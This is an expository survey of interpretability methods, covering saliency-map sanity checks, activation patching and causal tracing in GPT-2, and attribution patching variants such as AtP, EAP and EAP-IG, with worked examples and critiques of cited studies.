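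Researchers still use the test with this reservation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between maps made with the SplitLRP method before and after randomising the last three layers of VGG16. Some similarity is reasonable when the lower layers are intact, but a value this high suggests that the maps hardly depend on the randomised layers.

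The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which covers transformers for medical images, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its original after full randomisation, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with no negative values because, as vectors, they point in broadly the same direction. IG changed the most by cosine similarity, with a value of 0.628. The absolute values of two independent lists of normally distributed random numbers have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.64, so 0.628 need not mean that any of the original map was preserved.

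### Text classifiers

Text has no black background or edges, and a token's score is usually a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested whether these differences from images change the outcome in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They compared Inception with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. For each network, they computed IG both in its usual form and without the factor (x − x′), the difference between input and baseline.

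On images, much of the maps' structure came from this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of cascading randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of ordinary IG maps. On text, both versions were sensitive to randomisation, and the median cosine similarity with the original scores was near zero. Networks trained on shuffled labels also gave quite different token scores.

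Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to summing over embedding dimensions. In a random network, the products of gradient and embedding are positive in some dimensions and negative in others, so they largely cancel and the sum reflects little of the input. This explanation applies only to the signed sum, because the products don't cancel if a program takes their L2 norm instead. When the random gradients have roughly equal size at every token, the norm is approximately proportional to the length of the embedding, so tokens with long embeddings would rank high in any random network. The norm version of gradient times input may therefore fail on text where the signed version passes.

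The evidence is encouraging, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues report detailed results only for single examples and averages over ten. They also found that rank correlations varied more on text than on images, as expected for short sentences. With seven tokens, the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of scores has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so a value of 0.5 on one sentence could easily occur by chance. The results also may not carry over to models that write text, because BERT reads a whole sentence at once and outputs a label.

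### Methods that change the input

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, ran cascading randomisation on several methods that score features by removing them. These included occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values, which average over many combinations. For a network that predicts the quality of white wines from 11 measurements, the correlation between these methods' original and randomised scores fell to nearly zero once all the weights were random. For IG and gradient times input, the correlation stayed around 0.5. The trends were similar on three image datasets.

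Lin and colleagues also prove that removal-based scores change by at most a constant times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. Similar models therefore get similar scores, but very different models could too, so the evidence that these methods pass the test comes from the experiments. Removal-based scores can also reflect the input regardless of what the model has learned. For example, replacing a black patch with black changes nothing in any network, so the patch always scores zero.

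When an intervention replaces words in a text, a poor choice of replacement can make the resulting scores almost independent of the model. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of scoring words for BERT classifiers. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures the change in the log-odds of the predicted label. Input marginalisation, which is meant to avoid unnatural sentences, masks the word, uses BERT to predict likely replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probabilities.

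Pham and colleagues then re-initialised the classifiers' final layer. On film reviews, a word's score changed sign 71.41% of the time with leave-one-out and 62.27% with input marginalisation. The average change in size was also about 1.5 times smaller with input marginalisation. They take this as evidence that input marginalisation is less sensitive to the model. The sign figures support this only weakly, because unrelated scores with evenly split signs would disagree about 50% of the time, and both methods exceed that. Pham and colleagues also re-initialised only the final layer and used only three classifiers per dataset.

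Their explanation of the mechanism is much stronger. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts the hidden word "hot" with probability 0.9997. The average over replacements therefore comes almost entirely from the original sentence and can differ from the original output by at most 0.0003. As a result, "hot" gets a score near zero for any classifier, even one that depends on it completely. Such words are common, since BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on the three datasets Pham and colleagues used.

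### Random networks as a comparison for other methods

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument from saliency maps to most of interpretability. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for running thousands of statistical tests. The paper's similar example uses 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model whose weights were all random. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

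A correction for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations. The classifier's result is harder to correct, because random layers still pass on information about the words in the sentence. Its accuracy can be well above chance but no better than on another random network, so the baseline should be random networks rather than chance. The paper also cites earlier work in which circuit searches, and methods that use interventions to match a network to a causal model, produced plausible explanations of random networks. Causal methods therefore need to be tested on random networks as much as gradient methods do.

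The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on a set of random ones, and to report a finding only if the trained network stands out. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Instead of randomising the whole network, researchers can re-initialise a single block to test whether a finding depends on that block, or use a partly trained checkpoint to test whether it depends on the later stages of training. None of these methods requires training a large model again.

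### What a pass or a failure can establish

A clear failure is a good reason to reject a map. If a method ranks tokens the same way for a trained model and for fully random ones, on a prompt where they should depend on different tokens, the ranking cannot locate anything the model learned. The condition about the prompt matters because of Yona and Greenfeld's argument. Full randomisation avoids most of the problems that Binder and colleagues found with partly trained networks. It also makes sense to test the exact score a study reports, since gradient times input can pass when its signs are kept and fail when they are removed.

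Passing the test establishes much less, because a method can pass while giving scores to the wrong tokens. Suppose a program computes perfect token scores but a bug moves every score one token to the right, with the last score going to the first token. The bug shifts the trained and random maps in the same way, so the correlation between them does not change, and the buggy method passes whenever the perfect one does. In the IOI prompt, it would give the second "John" the score that belongs to the token before it. To detect this error, a researcher has to change the second "John", or the model's activations at that position, and measure the effect on the logit difference.

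## How does activation patching test whether a token position matters?

Activation patching overwrites the model's state at one token position and one layer at a time, so it can show how far into the network the model keeps using the state at that position. Replacing a word in the prompt, such as the second "John", shows only whether that word matters.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a simple version along these lines:

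1. Choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt that differs in one key detail. If both have the same number of tokens, every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. The model computes everything downstream from the new value.
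5. Compare the metric with its value in step 3, then repeat step 4 for the next activation.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the output towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

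In the notation of causal inference, the effect of patching an activation n is

effect of n = F(x_corrupted | do(n ← n(x_clean))) − F(x_corrupted)

F is the metric after a run on the given prompt, and n(x_clean) is the saved value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the formula with the two prompts exchanged and average it over many pairs of prompts. When the metric is a logit difference, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

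score = (F_patched − F_corrupted) / (F_clean − F_corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

### Following the answer through GPT-2 Small

Nanda applied activation patching to the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so its correct answer is "John". The metric is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Nanda patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one position at a time, which takes 168 patched runs (12 layers × 14 positions).

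The architecture alone determines much of the result. The first nine tokens are the same in both prompts and cannot receive information from later ones, so their states are identical in the two runs, and the 108 patches at those positions, out of 168, change nothing. Before the first layer, the runs differ only in the embedding of the changed name, so patching it turns the corrupted run into the clean run and must score 1. After the last layer, only the state at the final "to" affects the prediction.

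In the early layers, patching the state at the second "John" restores the preference for "Mary". Over layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts fairly sharply from that position to the final "to". The information doesn't pass through "gave", "the" or "bag".

A sweep like this can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts call for a name, so the sweep cannot locate the computation that determines that a name should come next. The swap also changes both the recipient's name, from Mary to John, and the recipient's position, from the second person mentioned to the first. The state at "to" could contain either fact, and the sweep would give the same result.

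Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used pairs of prompts that separate the recipient's name from its position. Both prompts say that John gave something away, so the right answer to both is "Mary", but one begins with "Mary and John" and the other with "John and Mary". They copied the whole residual-stream state at the final token after layer 8 from one prompt to the other. If this state mainly held the recipient's name, the answer would have stayed "Mary". Instead, the logit difference fell by 123.6% on average, changing sign, and the model predicted the wrong name in 54.8% of cases. A copied signal like "ignore the second name" would have this effect, because in the other prompt it removes Mary and leaves John. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal has a larger effect than the name.

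### Restoring the answer and breaking it

Nanda's sweep uses denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, while noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that the two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose a component has two inputs, each equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. Both gates therefore output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

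| Gate | Denoising one input | Noising one input |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 OR 0 = 1, fully restored | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |
| AND | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, fully broken |

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the run is corrupted. Noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour when the rest is clean. An activation can pass either test and fail the other. *PatchLens* describes an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. This is too strong, because if the behaviour requires two activations together (an AND gate), restoring only one has no effect even though it holds half of the information. Noising can similarly miss an activation that matters when other components do the same job or compensate for the disrupted one (self-repair).

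Real components usually fall between these extremes, but the effect of one still depends on the state of the others, so a single patch measures a component's effect in one context. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect measured by patching a single component includes its interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible when the model is nearly linear between them.

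Noising and denoising also identify different parts of a chain of computation. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the answer. Denoising restores the answer only at the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the results of all the earlier steps. The state at the final "to" after layer 8 scores high for the same reason. It is sufficient because it already includes the results of the earlier layers' computation, much of which happened at other positions.

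In the residual stream, patching one clean state into a corrupted run (denoising) is the same computation as corrupting the other 13 states in a clean run (noising), because the later layers of a standard transformer compute only from the states at the current layer. If the second "John" scores 1 at some layer, its clean state is sufficient there, and the model needs no clean state at any other position.

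### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, an influential early form of denoising, used no second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, like "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" corrupted each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and each run was repeated with ten different noise samples. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. The paper then restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the run without noise, while the subject's embeddings stayed noisy.

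Restoring a late state at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as it must. Surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject, such as "Needle", also helped. Restoring the best single state at that token raised the average probability to 19.5%, though this figure is somewhat inflated because it uses each prompt's best layer. When Meng and colleagues averaged each layer over all prompts, the effect peaked around layer 15, with a probability of 15.0% according to their appendix. The main text gives a gain of 8.7 percentage points, which would make the probability about 17%.

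They also restored the outputs of feed-forward or attention blocks in groups of ten neighbouring layers, because restoring a single block had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward blocks raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention blocks raised it by only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts by changing the weights of one such layer. They considered causal tracing more informative than integrated gradients.

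The average pattern has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive state was at "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was not at the last word, "Electric". These cases make sense, since "Windows", for example, is enough to identify Microsoft. Because of such exceptions, a researcher cannot use an average over 1,000 facts to determine which token matters in a particular prompt.

### Which corruption, and which metric?

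Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of real prompts, comparing Gaussian noise with swapping one subject for another, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". When they restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, they found a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token with noise, but a much weaker one with swaps. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

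The metric also changed which token looked important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones when measured with swaps and probabilities, but less important than them when measured with noise and logit differences. A claim about the "decisive token" would be hard to defend if it rested on only one of the four combinations of corruption method and metric.

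Patching several layers together raises the peak further. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. Such a result applies to the group as a whole and doesn't show that any single layer in it is important alone.

Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps to noise because noise may disrupt the model's normal workings as well as remove information. In the IOI task, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name when the prompt is ordinary. After a swap, the pattern is the same with the names exchanged. When noise is added to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention then recovers only about half of the logit difference (0.49), compared with all of it (1.04) after a swap.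 Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't conclude that results from noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps produced a sharper peak than noise did.

They also prefer the logit difference to the probability, because a probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 Small has two heads that make the right name less likely in the IOI task. After a swap, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch can lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which was too close to the average of all heads to meet their detection threshold. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads with it.

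The logit difference can also be misleading when a patch damages the model. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and the patch leaves the model with no preference between the names. The difference is then 0, which gives a score of 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the correct computation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend checking the two logits separately. They trust the logit difference most but suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the runs are complete.

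Even with a good metric, activation patching can miss components depending on which token is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and used the logit difference, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they detected all three with almost every combination of corruption method and metric.

### Activations the model never produces

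Patching mixes activations from two natural runs, and the result may not correspond to any prompt. The problem is easiest to see when a researcher replaces only part of a vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and always stays within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching coordinates in this way can produce unnatural vectors for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

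They also measured the departures from natural activations that three common techniques cause in real language models. These departures are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they are a serious problem if they activate a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts, because the patch might produce the expected answer through that pathway.

### The subspace illusion

Replacing a whole state shows that a position matters, but not which of its 768 dimensions carry the information. Researchers therefore sometimes patch along a single direction v, a vector of length 1:

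patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v

Here h is the original activation, and p and p′ measure how far the original and replacement activations extend along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for a direction v along which patching changes the output as intended.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this search can find directions that the model doesn't use. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

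h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. Because h₁ differs between the two inputs, the patch also raises h₂, and the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what patching h₃ would give, although h₃ hasn't changed.

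They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, in the feed-forward block of layer 8 at the final token. DAS found a direction in the block's hidden neurons along which patching reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Without that part, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching all of the block's neurons increased the logit difference by 8%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable part of the direction was removed. Patching the whole residual stream state had a similar effect.

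DAS's developers disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the test would also reject h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is correct. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction has no effect. When they remove that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, and doing so brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues note that the roles in the example are artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can exchange them.

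Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching along the suspect direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, patching along a direction in the residual stream changed the answer 70% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, and that three with effects as large as the suspect direction's would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts.

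Both groups' results suggest that the layer 8 feed-forward block contributes little to the position signal. It therefore seems sensible to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to distrust a direction that has a large effect when the whole component has none. Patching the full state at a token position avoids this problem because it doesn't require searching for a direction, although the resulting mixture of states may still be unnatural.

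Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Switching a pathway off showed whether a patch had depended on it. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) on this task depended mainly on those pathways, which gradient descent had found even though the model never used them on the unpatched prompts.

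In the unmodified models, no successful patch of a full state relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is encouraging for tests of token positions, but checking the range of each neuron can miss many patches that succeed by the wrong route. In the models with added pathways, the check caught 80% to 94% of these when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

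## How does attribution patching replace thousands of interventions with one backward pass?

Activation patching needs a new run of the network for every activation it tests. The residual-stream sweep on GPT-2 Small took only 168 runs, but the number grows quickly when patching smaller parts of larger models. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effects of all these patches from three passes through the network. Nanda introduced it under this name, but researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to remove to make it smaller.

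### The derivation

Suppose an activation has the value a in the run that a researcher wants to patch and a′ in the other run. Hold the prompt fixed, let the model recompute everything downstream, and treat the metric as a function F of this one activation. The true effect of the patch is F(a′) − F(a). If F is smooth, a Taylor expansion around a gives

F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇F(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + higher-order terms

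where H is the table of second derivatives at a. AtP keeps only the first term:

AtP score = (a′ − a) · ∇F(a)

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) find that the quadratic term is the largest part of the error.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that attribution patching (AtP) is essentially gradient times input with a baseline. AtP multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations that the model produced, rather than by the whole embedding, and it works at any layer. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing a second prompt.

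Nanda also tried the older form, which uses no second prompt, by multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient. This quickly picked out many of the important heads in the IOI task. But without a matched prompt to cancel what the two prompts share, heads that help the model predict that a name comes next can also score highly.

### Which run supplies the gradient

Nanda estimates the effect of denoising by multiplying the gradient from the corrupted run by the clean activation minus the corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effect of noising, so they use the gradient from the clean run and subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one.

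The two choices can give different answers even for a very simple metric. Take a single number a, with

F(a) = 3a − 0.5a²

The slope is 3 − *a*, so it falls as *a* rises. Patching *a* from 1 to 2 changes the metric from 2.5 to 4, a true effect of 1.5.

| Where the slope comes from | Slope | Estimated effect of moving from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The run being patched (a = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The other run (a = 2) | 1 | 1 |
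| Average along the path from 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

AtP uses the slope at the starting point and gives 2, which is too high by a third. For a patch in the opposite direction, from 2 to 1, AtP gives −1 when the true effect is −1.5, so it understates the component's importance. The error of 0.5 in each case is the quadratic term that AtP drops. Averaging the slope along the path, as integrated gradients does, removes the error. Taking the slope at the midpoint also removes it if the function is quadratic. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients also came close to the measured effect of patching a whole state at the position where a language model reads out its answer.

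In a real network, the effect of a patch also depends on the other activations in the run, as the AND and OR gates from the discussion of noising and denoising show. For inputs of 0 and 1, AND is the product xy, and its slope with respect to x is y. In the clean run y is 1, so the gradient predicts that noising x will break the output. In the corrupted run y is 0, so the gradient predicts that denoising x will do nothing. Both predictions are correct. OR is x + y − xy, with slope 1 − y, and the gradient again predicts the patch's effect correctly in both directions. AtP can therefore reproduce the difference between noising and denoising, but only if the gradient comes from the run that the patch would modify. With the gradient from the other run, the estimate for either gate would be completely wrong.

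The choice of run also limits the choice of metric. The KL divergence between the patched and clean outputs has zero gradient at the clean run (the same problem Fisher Scope avoids), so AtP would score every component as zero there. In the corrupted run, the divergence is usually positive and has a usable gradient.

Kramár and colleagues worked mostly with noising. When they tried denoising on the IOI task in Pythia-12B, their improved version of AtP produced notably worse rankings, and they had no satisfactory explanation. The result covers only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that accuracy measured in one direction holds in the other.

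### What the three passes cost

AtP requires one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, and one backward pass on the run that the patch would modify. The backward pass gives the gradient at every activation, not only at the embeddings. Each gradient includes every path by which the activation affects the output, just as a real patch lets the model recompute everything downstream. Computing each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

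Nanda estimated the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, AtP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold saving. The same calculation for the neurons of Chinchilla 70B gives a factor of almost 700 million.

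Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch so naively. A researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 runs, and then split only the 20 most important heads by position, which takes another 2,000. This shortcut makes activation patching feasible on a model of this size, though AtP would still take 800 times less compute. The shortcut can miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel out.

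Linearity makes the scores easy to combine. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. The effects of real patches don't necessarily add up this way, since two heads may do the same job. Adding scores across layers can also count the same effect twice, because part of a layer 7 head's effect may reach the output through a head in layer 8.

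Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend using AtP to decide what to patch. A researcher ranks all components by the size of their AtP scores, then patches those at the top to measure their real effects. This exposes false positives, which have high scores but little effect. False negatives are more serious, because nobody will patch a component whose score is wrongly near zero. Kramár et al. also compared AtP with several other shortcuts, such as patching random groups of components and inferring each one's share of the effect. AtP found the most important components with less compute than any of them.

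### Where the estimate worked in GPT-2 Small

Nanda tested the approximation on the IOI task by computing both the AtP score and the real patching effect for each activation. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and for quantities inside the heads, including the attention weights. They also agreed for the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward layers, except the first feed-forward layer. The approximation was bad for residual-stream states.

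Attribution patching uses a linear estimate, which is most accurate for small changes. This partly explains why it is more accurate for attention heads than for residual-stream states. A head contributes a small part of the vector at its position, so replacing its output changes that vector only slightly, while replacing a residual-stream state changes the entire vector.

Nanda nevertheless expected good estimates for the residual stream near the last layer, where the model has almost nothing left to compute except the logits. But layer normalisation causes a problem there. It removes differences in a vector's length, so the gradient is zero in the vector's own direction. Patching in a different state removes much of the old vector, which is a large change in that direction, and the linear estimate leaves this change out.

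For the first feed-forward layer, Nanda suggests a different reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to act as a second embedding, which later layers use in place of the original. The model only ever receives about 50,000 distinct tokens, so there is little reason for its response to change linearly between one token's vector and another's.

AtP is least accurate for residual-stream states, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which token positions matter. The sweep that traced the answer from the second "John" to the final "to" patched these states. Nanda found that the AtP version still showed the rough pattern, but there is little reason to rely on it for a short prompt, because 168 real patches take little compute. Kramár and colleagues also recommend real patches for whole layers, and consider AtP most useful for heads and neurons, which are numerous and have more nearly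 linear effects.

Good agreement in GPT-2 Small also doesn't guarantee good agreement in other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between AtP scores and patching effects was 0.089 (not statistically significant). For instruction changes involving directions, AtP predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative. A few components can also cause most of the error within a model. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of AtP's error.

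### From components to connections

A circuit consists of connections as well as components. In a transformer, the input to each component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones, so there is a connection, or edge, from every component to every later one. Each attention head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. With these inputs counted separately, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

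To patch one edge, a researcher changes the sender's contribution to one receiver's input and leaves every other receiver's input as it was. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the result:

EAP score of the edge from u to v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥF

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs in the two runs, and ∇ᵥF is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. Each receiver needs only one gradient for all the edges that lead to it, because its input is a plain sum of the senders' outputs, so a given change has the same effect whichever sender it comes from. The same three passes are therefore enough to score all 32,491 edges.

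Circuit searches usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so they identify which connections matter but not at which tokens. An edge that scores +2 at one position and −2 at another gets a total of zero. Researchers can keep the positions separate with little extra computation, but then the positions must line up across the prompts they average over.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier search method, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. ACDC patches the model's edges one at a time and removes those that hardly change the metric. EAP ranks all edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. The researchers tested how well each method recovered circuits already worked out by hand for three tasks: IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and Greater-Than, in which the model continues "The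 war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. EAP did best on two tasks and on average, and ACDC did best on the third when it used KL divergence as its metric.

This is surprising, because EAP approximates the kind of measurement that ACDC makes directly. Syed et al. then checked the approximation on the documentation task and found an R² of only 0.27 between EAP scores and real patching effects, which EAP overestimated by a factor of about two. The worst errors they examined were on edges that start at the embeddings. As they moved such an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply and then flattened, like the quadratic example above, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the change.

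The two results are compatible because a circuit search uses only the order of the scores, so a few large overestimates can greatly lower the R² between estimates and true effects without removing any edges from the circuit. Suppose a model has 100 edges, of which five have a true effect of 1 and the rest have none. An estimate gets 99 of them exactly right but gives one of the five important edges a score of 20. The R² is then 0.27, the same as in the experiment, but the five highest-scoring edges are still the right ones.

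The comparison measured how closely each method matched circuits that people had found, not how well it predicted patching effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect, and a method could match them better than ACDC does while estimating patching effects less accurately. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone, which fits the view that AtP is most useful as a first filter.

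### Averaging the gradient: EAP-IG

Finding most of the right components does not guarantee a working circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit. They ran the model on the clean prompt but replaced the activations on all edges outside the circuit with corrupted ones. The resulting score, called faithfulness, uses the same scale as a patching score, where 1 means the circuit fully restores the clean result. This circuit scored 0, and the corresponding Greater-Than circuit scored 0.51.

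They suspected saturation at the clean run. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (average of ∇ᵥF over m blended prompts)

Each blended prompt is a weighted mixture of the clean and corrupted token embeddings. The blends also give KL divergence a nonzero gradient, so researchers can use it as the metric. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5 steps, which takes about five times as much computation as EAP, and circuits found with three steps were about as faithful. Ordinary integrated gradients usually needs at least 20 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer are enough here because two matched prompts are closer together than an input and an all-zero baseline, and because finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

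They compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The difference was about 0.1 on Greater-Than, at least 0.2 on a task about capital cities, and largest on subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". On that last task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP left out the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer. Without it, many of the heads that EAP selected received no input.

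On IOI, however, EAP-IG didn't help much. With logit difference as the metric, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" followed by "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit and real patching did not. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that normally work against the right answer.

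EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges matched the real patching ranking less closely than EAP's did. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

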